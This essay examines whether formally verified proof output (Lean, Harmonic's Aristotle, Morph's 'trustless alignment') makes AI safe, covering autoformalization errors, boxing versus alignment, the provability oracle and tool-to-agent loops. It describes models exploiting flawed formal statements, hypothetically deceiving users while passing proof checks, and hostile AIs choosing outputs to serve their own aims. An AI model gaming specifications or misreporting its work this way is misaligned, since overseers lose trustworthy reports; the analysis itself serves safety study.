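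There is also a harder version, and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives Lean statements of both. In the harder one, each number in the sum must also be divisible by its base, or by some fixed higher power of its base, and the bases must have no factor common to all of them. The divisibility condition rules out the 1 and the 5 in the example, and 6 can't be made any other way. The two Lean statements look much alike, except that the harder one replaces a zero with a variable k that can't be zero and adds the condition on common factors.

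That zero makes the problem easy. Brown's criterion, a known result, concerns lists of whole numbers in increasing order that start with 1. If no entry exceeds the sum of all the earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, with each entry used at most once. The argument applies this to a single list of the powers of all the bases, including the 1 that each base contributes. For any power x in the list, the smaller powers of a base d add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). By the condition on reciprocals, these sums total at least x − 1 across all the bases, as the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the total falls short and the argument fails.

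Kevin Buzzard, who had also commented on Trinity, responded to the news by asking someone who knew Erdős's problems to confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom replied a few hours later that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two fairly obscure collections of problems from 1997. But Erdős and three colleagues had asked the harder version in the original 1996 paper, and the AI's proof did not appear to address it. Bloom thought that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997. Terence Tao, in comments that Mindplex quotes, said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis and that nobody had noticed until the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on the problem.

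Aristotle found and formalized a correct proof by itself within hours, exposing a flaw in a problem that had been in print for almost three decades. But Bloom said the problem was about as hard as one in a mathematical competition, and doubted that anyone had seriously tried to solve it before. Google DeepMind's page credits Alexeev, using Aristotle, with solving the easier version and lists no solver for the harder one.

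The Lean statement was accurate here, and the fault was in the English wording from 1997. Another result from the same period did depend on a mistranslation. The mathematician John Baez quotes Harmonic's claim that Aristotle had helped solve "multiple open Erdos problems", and counts three. He notes that for one of them, problem 480, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formal statement.

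Tenev hopes that Lean will let amateurs establish new results without needing an expert's attention. For problem 124, they would not have needed an expert to check the proof, but they would still have needed Bloom, or someone like him, to tell them what it proved.

### Later Erdős results

In January 2026 Aristotle contributed to a stronger result. Kevin Barreto, a student, and his friend Liam Price used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to find a solution to Erdős problem 728, and Barreto used Aristotle to turn it into a checked proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI on its own.

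Days earlier, on Christmas morning, Barreto had claimed the same distinction for problem 333. Within hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user found that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977. Even a perfect formal proof doesn't show that a problem was still open, because that depends on the mathematical literature.

Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 that an agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems that people had already written in formal logic. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine formal statements belonged to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of those problems. For two others it had proved only some of the parts or a variant, so those problems remain open. The last one, problem 741, used the word "density" (roughly the share of whole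 numbers that a set contains), which mathematicians define in several ways. The agent proved the statement under one definition and disproved it under another, and the question is still open under a third. Each of these Lean results can be correct, but none alone answers the question Erdős asked.

### How often translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurements. The researchers had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. Two language models then graded whether each translation that compiled had kept the original meaning, and human reviewers audited part of the grading. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the graders accepted only 57.7%. The reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong,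 which means that nearly a quarter of the agent's translations compiled but had the wrong meaning.

Zhang and colleagues also ran Aristotle on a random sample of 60 statements. It produced 53 translations that compiled, and a majority of the reviewers judged 47 of those faithful. The sample is small, but it suggests that when the tested version of Aristotle translated a textbook statement into valid Lean, it changed the meaning about one time in nine.

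Checking can even increase the number of wrong translations that compile. When GPT-5.2 translated the statements in one attempt, 54 compiled and the graders accepted 45 of them. When it received Lean's error messages and could try again, 203 compiled and the graders accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the grading therefore rose from 9 to 76. A run could end as soon as the code compiled, and changing what a statement means is sometimes the easiest way to make it compile.

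Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated over 94% of the statements into code that compiled, and GPT-5.2, now the only grader, accepted 83% of the statements for each model. It rejected 54 of their translations, but two other AI systems reviewed these more closely and classified only four as real errors. Most of the others were mistakes by the grader or faults in the textbook statements. These figures probably make the models look more reliable than they are, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the improvement is large, and it is the best evidence that ordinary users may soon be able to rely on machine translation for textbook mathematics.

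Research mathematics is harder to translate because a statement often depends on definitions and conventions from many pages earlier. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a 460-item test that supplies this context and compares the English with the Lean phrase by phrase. *MathAtlas* (2026), which introduces a graduate-level benchmark, reports that earlier work concentrated on Olympiad and undergraduate problems and did not measure whether definitions matched.

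Experts can also disagree about whether a translation is faithful. The study by Zhang and colleagues includes a textbook statement that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Some matrices have no inverse, but Mathlib assigns them an "inverse" of zero. This makes the Lean version false, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets its conditions but does not contain the identity matrix. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

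For now, the safest procedure is to have an expert approve the statement before the AI starts on the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom did this for their benchmark of 68 open conjectures. Most of the Lean statements came from an existing library, and Bloom reviewed the 18 that a machine had translated. Where Erdős had left a problem vague, Bloom chose the version that best captured its spirit. A submission counted only if it proved or disproved exactly the approved statement. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and four other AI systems solved none. When a system succeeds on this benchmark, readers can be confident about which question it answered, though that confidence depends on Bloom's judgment as well as on Lean.

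### Explanations and questions outside mathematics

Most users will read an explanation of a proof before the proof itself, if they read the proof at all. Achim argues that Lean is the most interpretable way to present mathematics, because a reader can click on any term and follow it back to its definition. Aristotle also adds comments to its code to explain what each part does, but a comment can be wrong even when the file passes every check. For problem 728, Nat Sothanaphan had ChatGPT explain the Lean proof in ordinary mathematical language. If the explanation had misdescribed a step, the Lean check would not have revealed it. This matters more for proofs that run to millions of lines, because people must rely almost entirely on the explanation.

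Many questions can't be answered with a Lean proof. Before interviewing Harmonic's founders, Nathan Labenz gave Aristotle some deliberately silly requests. When he asked it to prove that 2 + 2 = 4, it cited a theorem from Mathlib. When he asked it to prove that "all is love", it replied that this was a philosophical statement outside Lean's scope. It also declined to prove that Jeffrey Epstein did not kill himself, because that was a claim about current events.

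These were the right responses, but Lean's kernel was not responsible for them. Tenev said the first version of Aristotle would have built a formal theory of "all is love" and given "a correct proof that it's probably true". Harmonic had since added constraints to steer people toward uses where the product is more valuable. A system free to define "love" can choose a definition that makes the theorem easy to prove, and the kernel will accept the proof however silly the definition is. If the system then told the user that all is love, it would be presenting an unsupported claim as true, even though the attached proof was valid.

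More serious questions raise the same problem. Achim's example of mathematical reasoning is doing your taxes. A Lean proof could show that the amount you owe follows from your income and a formal version of the tax rules, but not that you reported your income correctly or that the formal rules match the law. Tenev can imagine a later version of Aristotle that turns news from the internet into axioms and uses them to check facts. Any mistakes in the news would carry over into its axioms. Achim is more cautious and expects the approach to extend only to quantitative and logical questions. He also said that some things about the universe can be learned only by experiment.

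Harmonic's claim therefore holds up well when a user supplies the right formal statement and asks only for a proof, because a false answer is then very unlikely. But in its press release, Harmonic promised reliability in high-stakes, real-world applications, where the user also depends on facts, definitions and translations that Lean does not check.

### Correctness and honesty

Achim made a broader claim when Labenz asked whether Harmonic studies what goes on inside its models. He said people often use interpretability as a proxy for trustworthiness because they want to make sure a system does the right thing and follows the user's intent. In his view, Harmonic had "solved the trustworthiness question upfront" by having its system output formally verified work.

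Calling an answer free of hallucination because its proof was checked confuses correctness with honesty. An answer is correct if it is true, while a model is honest if it doesn't try to give people a false picture, either by what it asserts or by what it leaves out. A model that gives a wrong answer but warns that it is unsure is honest but incorrect. A model can also be correct but dishonest, and its Lean proof would still pass. For example, it could prove the easier version of a problem, knowing that the user wanted the harder one, and let the user believe it had solved the harder one. It could also claim to have searched the literature when it hadn't, or hide an error it had noticed in the formal statement.

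There is no evidence that Aristotle has done any of this deliberately. Problem 480 shows a simpler risk that doesn't require intent to deceive. A search for any proof the kernel will accept doesn't penalize exploiting a flaw in the statement, and if training also rewards any accepted proof, exploiting the flaw earns the same reward as solving the intended problem. The user needs the system to report the flaw, and a proof checker can't be used to check whether it has.

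Reliable mathematical proofs and other checkable answers are valuable, but they are at most one part of alignment. A model could give them consistently and still mislead people about everything else, including what it has done, what it intends to do and how confident it is.

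## Is checking every output a form of alignment?

In *Verified Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay about Trinity, Morph Labs argued that if people can independently check everything a model produces, they don't need to know whether it is honest, and its safety no longer depends on faith in its training or architecture. Morph called this kind of safety "trustless alignment". Its launch page for Trinity, quoted on an online forum by Shkotin (2025) in *Trinity*, promised mathematical knowledge that "requires no trust in the AI system itself".

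The promise about mathematical knowledge is sound if the formal statement is right. "Trustless alignment" is a much larger claim because it covers the safety of the system that proved the theorem as well as the truth of the theorem.

### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, Morph's argument needs three premises:

1. People can independently validate every output of the system.
2. An output that passes validation is safe.
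3. The system affects the world only through outputs that have passed.

If all of these conditions hold, the system is safe whatever its aims, and nobody has to trust the model or the people who trained it. Morph's summary of the argument includes only the ability to validate outputs, but the conclusion doesn't follow without the other conditions.

The idea is older than Morph. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that people could require AI systems, even inscrutable ones, to supply safety proofs for the actions they recommend. A computer could then check each proof, whatever the AI's aims. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (2026), Avni, Dolev and colleagues call their version "proof-carrying output". The AI returns a machine-checkable proof with its answer, because people may not be able to understand its reasoning. Tegmark and Omohundro's version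 has an advantage over Morph's because the AI must prove that an action is safe, whereas a proof of a theorem about the abc conjecture has no bearing on what anyone should do.

Morph also expected verification to make AI more capable. It argued in its essay that reasoning models improve only on problems whose answers people can verify, such as mathematics with known solutions or code with test cases. A kernel eases that limit because it can check a proof of something nobody has proved before. TWIML AI's summary of its interview with Christian Szegedy, then Morph's chief scientist, presents formal reasoning as both a path to safety and a source of data for training models that surpass human scientists in specialized fields. The method Morph offers as a substitute for trust would therefore also produce stronger systems, which could do more damage if a check failed.

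### Szegedy and Hong on trusting outputs

Szegedy argues that the informal reasoning of language models is prone to error and subversion, while a formal system accepts only valid steps. He has good reason to worry about subversion, because he helped discover adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network misjudges them. If one language model grades another's argument in prose, persuasive wording may get an invalid step through, by accident or by design, but it has no effect on a kernel.

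This helps anyone who has to judge an argument from a source they don't trust. Formal reasoning protects the argument from bad steps, but a system can still subvert it beforehand through its choice of definitions and conclusion. A Lean proof also doesn't record why the model did what it did, such as why Aristotle tried one lemma and dropped another.

Carina Hong of Axiom has suggested that verification can replace some interpretability work. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview, she contrasted examining a model's internal behavior with trusting its outputs once it has generated them. Checking outputs works for proofs. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) how he checked the proof. He scanned the source files for unproved assumptions, compiled all 175,187 modules and ran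 the proof through two independent kernels, with no errors. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run these checks on Claude's proof, and he published the scripts so that anyone who distrusts Claude can repeat the checks without it.

Researchers also study a model's internals to find out what it is trying to do, including whether it is hiding something. Hong's approach does not replace this work. TBPN Digest points out that Axiom has not yet shown in practice that excelling at mathematics leads to a general way of verifying AI.

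### Containment under another name

Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about formal methods and AI security, objected that Morph had described boxing and called it alignment. He uses "boxing" to mean policing the boundary between an AI and the world, and "alignment" to mean making that policing unnecessary. He wasn't sure how to tell whether the distinction was important or a quibble that only people who spend time on LessWrong, a forum long used to debate AI risk, would notice, since he is one of those people.

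Dougherty is right about the word "alignment". A proof checker does not change a model's aims, so "trustless alignment" is a form of containment. It is harder to say how much the distinction matters, and there is a good case that it matters less than it seems.

Max von Hippel, a co-founder of the autoformalization startup Benchify, presents much of that case in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for attempts to use formal methods to audit the work of AI that may be misaligned. Von Hippel describes it as "about the box, not the monster you put in it". The same box can hold any developer's model, including one that nobody understands, and it would still be useful if alignment turned out to be impossible. Similarly, a bank can reject a payment that exceeds the balance without knowing the customer's intentions.

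In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel adds that alignment alone can't make a model safe. A thief who wants to break into a bank's computers can claim to be the bank's own engineer looking for weaknesses, so even a well-meaning model may help the wrong person. That is a fair point against relying on alignment alone, but it doesn't favor proof checkers, which have no information at all about who is asking.

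Von Hippel's proposal also makes the distinction between containment and alignment less clear. He would have the AI build an app, for example, and then prove that it had done so "in an aligned manner", with no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviors. The required properties could be broad enough to encode general values. If people could write such requirements, they would get much the same app from a misaligned model as from an aligned one, so the distinction would hardly matter for that task.

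Containment works only where the checker is installed, so someone who runs a copy of the model without it gets no protection. An aligned model would keep its aims wherever it ran, at least until someone retrained it. Von Hippel concedes that his approach costs more than having no safety system. With models that anyone can download, he says, advocates have to convince each customer, as well as the company that made the model, to use the safety system.

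Containment also requires a more robust checker. If a model is trying to help, the checker only has to catch honest mistakes, but if the model has other aims, the checker has to withstand a deliberate search for its weaknesses, possibly by a system more capable than the people who built it. Von Hippel lists this among the flaws in his own program. He and Dougherty have started testing Lean for inconsistencies in their spare time, and he thinks researchers need to "verify the verifiers".

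Unlike a proof about the model itself, a record of valid proofs gives a company hardly any reason to expand what its system may do. A model that has submitted ten thousand valid proofs and never tried anything else could be aligned, or it could be misaligned but permitted to output only valid proofs. A developer who relaxed the restrictions anyway would be relying on the trust that Morph hoped to make unnecessary.

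None of the current systems acts only through validated outputs, a condition that also matters to Vlad Tenev's argument that constrained outputs make AI safer. Aristotle answers users in English, Gauss searches the mathematical literature while it works, and Claude found the Riemann proof in long exchanges with a mathematician. A kernel checks the resulting Lean code but not the conversation.

Dougherty now favors a kind of boxing himself. In the arrangement he describes, an AI could affect the world only by proving that its code met a specification written by human overseers. He doesn't expect this to contain an arbitrarily powerful superintelligence. He is betting that AI will become far better than people at writing proofs before it becomes too dangerous to contain, leaving a period when checked outputs are both available and useful. The events of 2026 support the part of the bet about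 proofs. Nobody knows how long such a period would last, but his proposal seems the most defensible version of Morph's idea, and it treats the box as temporary.

### Correct outputs that do harm

The weakest part of Morph's argument is the premise that a validated output is safe. A checker accepts every output that meets the formal statement and does not distinguish among them.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to assign three nurses to three night shifts, and the only formal requirement is one nurse per night. A checker would accept all 27 possible schedules, including the three in which one nurse works every night. If the hospital adds that nobody may work twice, six schedules remain, and the AI still decides which one the hospital receives. It could ask about the nurses' plans and try to please them, or choose the schedule that served some other purpose, and its proof of compliance would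 be equally good. Paul Christiano, who thought boxing an AI was worth studying but not a good idea, made the general point in 2010 in the discussion of *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* He argued that a proof checker ensures that an answer is correct, but a hostile AI could still use everything else about the answer against the user.

This freedom may not matter for a theorem that people have already stated. Every valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes the same fact, so anyone who uses only that fact doesn't need to know which proof the AI found. The freedom matters a great deal for software, because two programs that meet the same specification can differ in every respect the specification leaves open. Von Hippel acknowledges that code could satisfy every condition people wrote down and still be dangerous in some way they failed to specify.

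A correct answer can also be harmful because it is correct. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack roughly halves the scheme's security in bits. A scheme meant to withstand 2^128 steps of computation would then withstand only about 2^64. The attack takes a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had released as a challenge, so anyone can check it by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys.

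A second result from the same project, an attack on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES, needs about 2^89 operations, so nobody can run it. The blog post suggests that a Lean proof could help confirm such a result, provided that experts check that the theorem is stated correctly. The HAWK result is easier to validate, but it is also much closer to a usable attack. Nobody had adopted HAWK, so the discovery did no damage and probably prevented some. If HAWK had been protecting bank accounts, a thief could have used the same check to confirm that the attack worked.

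Something closer to that came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, but they reported them to the US government, restricted access and withheld their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

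Nothing suggests that the models had bad aims, since the companies test cryptographic abilities on purpose. The results are real mathematical facts, so a proof checker would accept a correct proof of them. Any protection comes from people deciding who may see the results. Morph could reply that it never meant a kernel to replace such decisions, and that validation only helps people know what they have. That would be reasonable, but safety would then depend on the judgment of whoever receives the output and on whether the model gives it to the wrong person.

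### Decisions without a formal statement

One way to repair the argument is to check outputs against a statement of safety, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, but someone has to write that statement. The formal-methods company Galois explains in *Specifications Don't Exist* that verification can't start without a specification, and that a specification usually covers only part of what a system does. Its example is the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that a safe program will not make memory errors. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't cover the many other things the program might do.

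Most decisions that people would want to give a powerful AI have no formal statement. For a decision about whether to approve a drug, for example, Lean could confirm that the trial's statistics were calculated correctly, but not that the benefits are worth the side effects, because nobody has a formal definition of "worth it" that patients, doctors and regulators would accept.

Even some harms from software are hard to specify. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Andrew Dickson imagines trying to prove that a program will never trigger a fault in another computer on the internet through a series of innocent-looking interactions. A specification could forbid the program to affect anything at all, but such a program would be useless, and Dickson notes that this approach leads back to the boxing problem.

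Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, is more hopeful. He recommends that a verifier check the answer while a person checks the question. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the person would check a one-line statement, which is far less work than reading the proof. Miranda also offers a self-described "hot take" that most of what people care about, including love, could be expressed mathematically. If so, much of the work of overseeing AI would be asking the right question.

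He may be right that nothing rules this out in principle. But a checker needs an actual statement, and nobody has one for most human concerns. A rough statement could be worse than none, because a capable system would search for outputs that meet its wording, whether or not they meet its intent. Dougherty expects formal versions of human values to fail this way. Problem 480 was a small, harmless example, in which Aristotle exploited an error in the statement.

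Von Hippel, who wants scalable formal oversight to succeed, says that nobody has "even remotely" solved the problem of making specifications easier to write, and that his program probably can't work until someone does. A reader replied, and von Hippel agreed, that better tools would only move the difficulty, because checking that an output follows from a specification can't establish that the specification describes the world accurately.

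Miranda doesn't expect the human role to disappear. He suspects that knowing what a human wants may require being human. On that view, output checking would let people supervise much longer arguments than they could read, but they would still have to know what they wanted and state it correctly.

### The provability oracle

Years before these companies existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and several co-writers considered how tightly people would have to restrict an AI before they no longer needed to trust it. Their Arbital page *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue, partly in note form, between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that this is as safe as it sounds.

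Bob first replies that such an AI is safe only if its builders manage to make answering questions its only goal. Alice responds by isolating the computer, telling the AI nothing about its surroundings and limiting its answers to a few bits. Bob still objects that if the AI is asked which of two policies would be better for the world, it could pick the one that suits its own aims, and the people asking would have no way to tell.

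Alice's last design removes advice altogether. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI submits a proof in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard system of axioms for mathematics. Nobody reads the proof; a verifier checks it and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. Bob agrees that this "might actually work".

The AI can't substitute an easier theorem, because people have already fixed the statement. It can't make an unprovable claim look proved, because only a valid proof produces a 1. It also can't choose which of many correct answers to deliver. It can still withhold a proof, so a 0 could mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it held one back. A 1 requires no trust in the AI, which makes this design the purest example of what Morph was promising.

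Bob complains that the system is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the machine could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob grants that some fields would be decades ahead. But he says that at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's own organization, most of the work is thinking up theorems, and he estimates that the machine would have advanced the institute's research by perhaps a week or a month. When Alice proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too, Bob objects that its suggestions could influence the design of future AI.

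Bob sets a very high standard by asking for a "pivotal achievement" that would protect people from other superintelligent systems, at least for a while. Anyone who thinks that many moderate improvements could reduce the danger will find the oracle more attractive than he does. His question is still a good one for the companies: which theorem would they ask for, and what would people do differently once they knew it was true?

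### The oracle after the Riemann proof

Alice's example is no longer hypothetical, though nobody used her design to get the answer. The checking came closest to her design. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that the kernels were given only an inert export of the proof to check, and the kernels' result amounts to the 1 in Alice's example.

Almost everyone wants more than that. The communities ended their announcement by looking forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. By November 22 the draft ran to 265 pages and reduced the theorem to 13 hypotheses that it had not yet proved. Mathematicians read proofs to learn methods, so they have a strong reason to open the channel that Alice closed, as will most people who pay for an AI's work.

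Recent events also make Bob's word "useless" seem too strong. The public knows little more about the cryptographic weaknesses than that they exist and that the newer post-quantum standards don't share them. That is barely more than a yes-or-no answer, but it gives organizations a good reason to change their systems sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI, who know the details, have moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. A yes-or-no answer could also be valuable if the theorem were that a program people already use has no faults of a certain kind. If the AI also wrote the program, people would again be accepting a long and complicated output from it.

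Bob's remark that most of the work is thinking up theorems has held up better. Axiom wants to build a system that proposes its own conjectures, the extension that worried him. For pure mathematics his worry seems remote, because a bad conjecture mostly wastes time. It would be more serious if researchers used such a system to decide how to build the next generation of AI, since a checker could confirm each theorem without showing whether the theorems together were leading researchers in a good direction.

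Yudkowsky did not find the Riemann proof reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his view that people had long named this problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to generalize to anything that people can definitely test, including improving AI's ability to build AI. He compares the result to a private company announcing that it has produced a huge quantity of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that could enrich it further.

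This is consistent with the dialogue, in which the answer about the Riemann hypothesis was harmless but the machine that gave it was dangerous. Yudkowsky's forecast could be wrong. Experiments in AI research take longer than checking a proof with a kernel, and their results are harder to interpret, so the methods may not carry over as easily as he expects. Rechecking the proof would not help settle this, because the dispute is about what the same methods can do outside mathematics.

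## Is an AI safer because it only does mathematics?

Harmonic's founders also expect their methods to apply far beyond mathematics, but they are much less worried than Yudkowsky. In a February 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Tudor Achim predicted that by 2030 AI would supply a consistent theory for anything people can pose mathematically. He said physics might then have five rival theories that unify gravity with quantum mechanics, and physicists would have to wait for colliders powerful enough to test which is right. Nathan Labenz asked whether the founders worried about the safety of such systems.

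Vlad Tenev said Harmonic was not very worried for now, because it tightly limits what its model Aristotle can output. He expected the first dangers from AI to look like cybersecurity incidents, caused by models that run on their own and send requests to other systems. Aristotle, he said, was not going to send a request to anyone's Gmail account. He said Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connected the model to the outside world and the output was no longer just Lean files.

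Tenev's answer is modest because he described a temporary situation and said what would end it. A lasting argument that mathematical AI is safe would require that its outputs stay limited, that its ability stay narrow, that mathematics itself be harmless, and that people keep control of how fast the system improves. Tenev relied only on the limited outputs, and those began to change within weeks.

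### How long the outputs stay limited

In March 2026 Harmonic released Aristotle Agent, which programmers can run from a command line. It can work for up to 24 hours without help, according to *Robinhood CEO Vlad Tenev touts autonomous mathematician as Harmonic unveils Aristotle Agent*. Harmonic's product page, *The AI agent that proves software correct*, advertises the system as "Fully Agentic" and able to edit files directly in a customer's code repository. A repository is less exposed than an email account, and developers normally review changes before they release them. But other people run the resulting software, and a kernel checks only the properties that someone has stated as theorems. By Tenev's own test, Harmonic should already be taking safety more seriously than it did in February.

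By the middle of that month, one user had made Aristotle part of an autonomous system. *Clawristotle* (Ilin, 2026) describes a ten-day project to formalize a theorem about the equilibrium of a charged plasma. Claude Code repeatedly criticized the existing code, planned the next steps, tried to fill in missing proofs, sent the hardest lemmas to Aristotle, and worked the results back into the project. It often ran overnight. Ilin typed 229 prompts and the agents took more than 27,200 turns, over a hundred per prompt. Aristotle proved 111 lemmas and found counterexamples to 28 others.

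Aristotle only received lemmas and returned Lean code, which was as limited a role as Tenev could want. But the project as a whole still worked as an agent that pursued a goal for days.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular library for testing software, makes the general point in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He considers "tool AI", meaning AI that answers requests and takes no actions itself, an unstable proposal. As soon as someone releases a tool, someone else will ask it which action would be best and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. The rest takes a few lines:

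```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    ask the tool which action would be best now
    carry out that action
    tell the tool what happened
```

The tool only answers questions, but the tool and the loop together make an agent. Hatfield-Dodds considers a trivial loop like this the only difference between a tool and an agent.

A system that outputs only Lean is harder to turn into an agent than a general model is, but "it only outputs proofs" makes it sound more limited than it is. A general model can suggest a next step in almost any situation, while a Lean-only system that is used to control a robot needs a formal description of the robot and its surroundings before it can suggest anything. With that description, it can plan. Suppose someone asks it to prove that a sequence of at most 20 moves takes the robot from the door to its charger. The proof would usually consist of the moves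 themselves and a check that they work, and another program could extract the moves and send them to the robot.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has met the same objection. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would develop causal theories about the world and use them only to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. It would have no lasting goals and no way to act except by answering. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that if someone asked such a system how to cure cancer, its plan could include building an agent to do the work. Quinn Dougherty puts the criticism in programmers' terms, saying that nobody can block agency without also banning loops and the ordinary command that lets one program start another.

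*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio and others, 2026) proposes separating the part of an AI system that acts from the predictor, which has to stay honest. Training keeps the predictor indifferent to the consequences of its answers. People could put the agency into ordinary code around the predictor, where they could read and audit the whole system's goals instead of having them hidden in a neural network. The paper leaves the design of a full agent for later work.

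Harmonic can make only part of that reply. Ilin published all his prompts, so anyone can inspect how he ran the project, but Claude, itself a neural network, decided what to do next. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he aims to get safety by changing what training rewards, so that honesty is built into the AI. Harmonic, by contrast, rewards accepted proofs, and the limits on Aristotle's output come from the product built around it.

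Still, limited outputs lower the risk for now. A prover that can only return a file can't email anyone, spend money or copy itself to another computer, so an accident requires some other program or person to take the next step. People can keep records and intervene at that step. Hatfield-Dodds shows that someone can add a loop, but not that every user will. Harmonic runs Aristotle on its own service, so it can cut off a user who connects the model to something dangerous. It would lose that option if it let people download the model.

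### Whether the ability stays narrow

Harmonic can't easily argue that its AI is safer because it is narrow, since its business depends on mathematical ability carrying over to other fields. The founders' thesis is that mathematics is reasoning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, an interview with one of the company's investors, Achim said that people who become very good at mathematics tend to be good at other quantitative subjects, so a system that is very good at mathematics should turn out to be very good at science and engineering too. When Harmonic raised its $100 million round, it said it expected Aristotle to help solve open problems in physics and computer science. Tenev has said he would like Aristotle to run a spacecraft one day, like a benevolent version of HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A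 Space Odyssey*.

Axiom's Carina Hong expects mathematical ability to carry over to other fields. She told Thought Economics that a model that is strong at mathematical reasoning is likely to be strong at coding too, and that one with both skills is often very good at the more mechanical parts of legal reasoning, such as tax, contract and bankruptcy law.

The evidence these founders give for transfer is thin. Tenev mainly cites his own experience of finding programming and contracts easy to pick up after a year of graduate mathematics. Hong mentions that many top law students come from science and engineering. But people who do well in mathematics may already have been good at learning other things, and a neural network need not learn the way a person does. Achim's best evidence is about code. He called it an open secret in the industry that training on a lot of code makes models much better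 at reasoning tests, and he expected mathematics to help at least as much.

*Aristotle Learns to Code* reports how Harmonic's Aristotle system performed on Verina, a benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta that tests whether programs match their formal specifications. Aristotle proved 160 of the 189 specifications correct and 23 false, leaving six unresolved. This is a strong result, and it means a system known for Olympiad problems can do useful work on code. But it is weak evidence for the broader thesis, because proving something about a program in Lean is still theorem proving.

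A better experiment would take two copies of the same model, train one further on only checked mathematics, and compare them on tasks that have no proof checker, such as planning a laboratory study or negotiating a contract. The success of general models can't settle the question because their developers train them on so many subjects that nobody can tell how much the mathematics contributed.

Aristotle may not be very narrow to begin with. Achim said that Harmonic sometimes starts from pretrained models, which have already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. People asked the first public version questions about biology, medicine and economics, and Tenev was surprised by how many of them it could build a formal theory for. Harmonic then restricted it for commercial reasons, and Tenev expects its range to widen again. This makes Aristotle very different from Alice's oracle, whose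 builders would tell it nothing about the outside world.

If mathematical ability doesn't transfer to other subjects, Aristotle will be safer in the way a calculator is, but Harmonic will fall well short of its ambitions. If it does transfer, Aristotle will be a general reasoner, and its training on theorems will no longer limit what it can do.

A middle position is that skill in mathematics might carry over to physics and engineering but not to persuasion or deception. Achim, who doubts that the approach will extend to history essays, leans this way. A superhuman engineer with no talent for manipulating people would be less dangerous than one with that talent, although people could still use its designs to do harm. Nobody has shown that the skills separate this way, but this is the version of the narrowness argument most worth testing.

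### Mathematics that can do damage

Achim cites number theory as proof that abstract work pays off. He told The Cognitive Revolution that people long thought it had no practical use, and now the security of the digital economy depends on it. The same history is a reason to doubt that mathematics is harmless. If that security depends on certain problems being hard, someone who finds an easy way to solve them can do a great deal of damage.

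A small example shows how this could happen through a Lean file. RSA, a widely used kind of encryption, publishes a large number and keeps secret the two primes that multiply to give it. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. With a very small number, the theorem and proof look like this:

```
theorem factors : ∃ p q : ℕ, 1 < p ∧ 1 < q ∧ p * q = 8633 :=
  ⟨89, 97, by norm_num⟩
```

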